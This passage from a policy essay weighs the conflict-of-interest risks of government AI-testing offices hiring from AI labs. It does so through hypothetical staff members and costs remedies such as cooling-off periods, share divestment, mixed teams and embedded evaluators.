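Priya is the kind of recruit that defenders of hiring from the labs have in mind. She has rare skills, owns no shares, and would normally stay out of tests of her old lab's models for a year. She could still go easy on other labs that might hire her. But she works in a team, and if CAISI published its methods and results, finding a serious flaw would help her career.

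Luis may be a greater risk than Priya, since he wants a lab to hire him and has more discretion, yet he would pass any test that looked only at where people had worked. Raising a threshold by a few points would please every lab that might hire him. Making him wait before joining a lab would reduce the temptation to do this, and so would requiring a second person to approve his thresholds.

Helen's case supports the critics most clearly. She would gain $100,000 if lifting an export order raised her old lab's share price by 5 percent, and she plans to return to the lab. Her knowledge might be useful, but the White House could get much of it by asking her questions without giving her a say in the decision. If she wants the job, she should sell her shares and, as long as she plans to go back, stay out of any decision about the lab.

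The Revolving Door Project's proposal to keep people from AI companies out of top jobs would probably exclude Helen but wouldn't affect Luis.

Omar has no personal stake in any lab, although he may have friends at several. If his superiors tell him to withhold an embarrassing report, the labs still benefit. Tighter rules on shares or future jobs would not prevent this. To publish it, he would need a legal duty to do so or a superior who can't easily dismiss him.

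### What the remedies would cost

A remedy that drives away good recruits can do more damage than the bias it prevents. These are the main options:

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Longer cooling-off period, with pay | Hope of a lab job | High unless the pay is generous |
| Selling shares | Financial interest | Moderate, and higher for staff of private labs |
| Mixed teams | Loyalty to one lab, shared outlook | Low per person, but needs more people |
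| Published methods | Hidden favors of most kinds | Probably none |
| In-house training | Ties to a past employer | Low, but slow |
| Evaluators inside labs | Dependence on what labs choose to reveal | Uncertain |

Publishing its methods gives an office the most benefit for the least effort, since researchers generally like to publish. The main danger is that labs will train their models to pass a test they have read about. An office can limit this by describing how a test works while keeping the questions secret.

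A paid cooling-off period, known in Britain as gardening leave, would be expensive for a small office. Suppose CAISI has 28 staff on $200,000 each and a quarter of them leave every year. Paying all seven their salaries for six months would cost $700,000, or 7 percent of a $10 million budget. If each could have earned $600,000 a year at a lab, they would still lose $200,000 each over the six months. Matching their lab pay would raise the cost to $2.1 million, or 21 percent of the budget. The office could save money by applying the rule only to people like Luis, whose decisions affect every lab.

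A recruit who sells her shares faces tax and delay, and also gives up any later gains. If she sells a $3 million stake and the price then rises by half, she has given up $1.5 million, less whatever she earned on the money elsewhere. That might deter someone who expects her lab to keep growing, but she would also have the most to gain from a lenient report if she kept her shares.

Mixed teams work best in larger offices. An office covering five fields would need 15 people to put a former lab employee, an academic and someone from an independent evaluator in each. That is more than half of CAISI's staff, and each field would still have only one person with lab experience.

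In-house training produces testers who have never worked at a lab, but it also makes them attractive to labs. If training takes two years and a typical trainee leaves a year later, the office pays for three years to get one year of skilled work. At the Institute for Progress' estimate of $350,000 per person per year, each skilled year costs $1.05 million. If trainees stay for four years after training, that falls to $525,000. An office should probably spend some of its training budget on keeping the people it has trained.

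The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see how a lab trains and tests its models without having worked for one, which would weaken the argument that only the labs can supply such knowledge. Governments could also rely less on hiring from the labs by building their own technical capacity, as Wei and colleagues suggest. But evaluators who work alongside a lab's staff every day may gradually adopt their view of what counts as safe. They would also learn how much more the lab's staff earn, which might tempt them to take jobs there.

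Moving evaluators between labs would reduce the first problem, but they would spend more of their time learning new systems. If it takes two months to learn a lab's internal systems, an evaluator on a six-month posting spends a third of her time learning them. On an 18-month posting she spends only a ninth, but she has another year to make friends at the lab.
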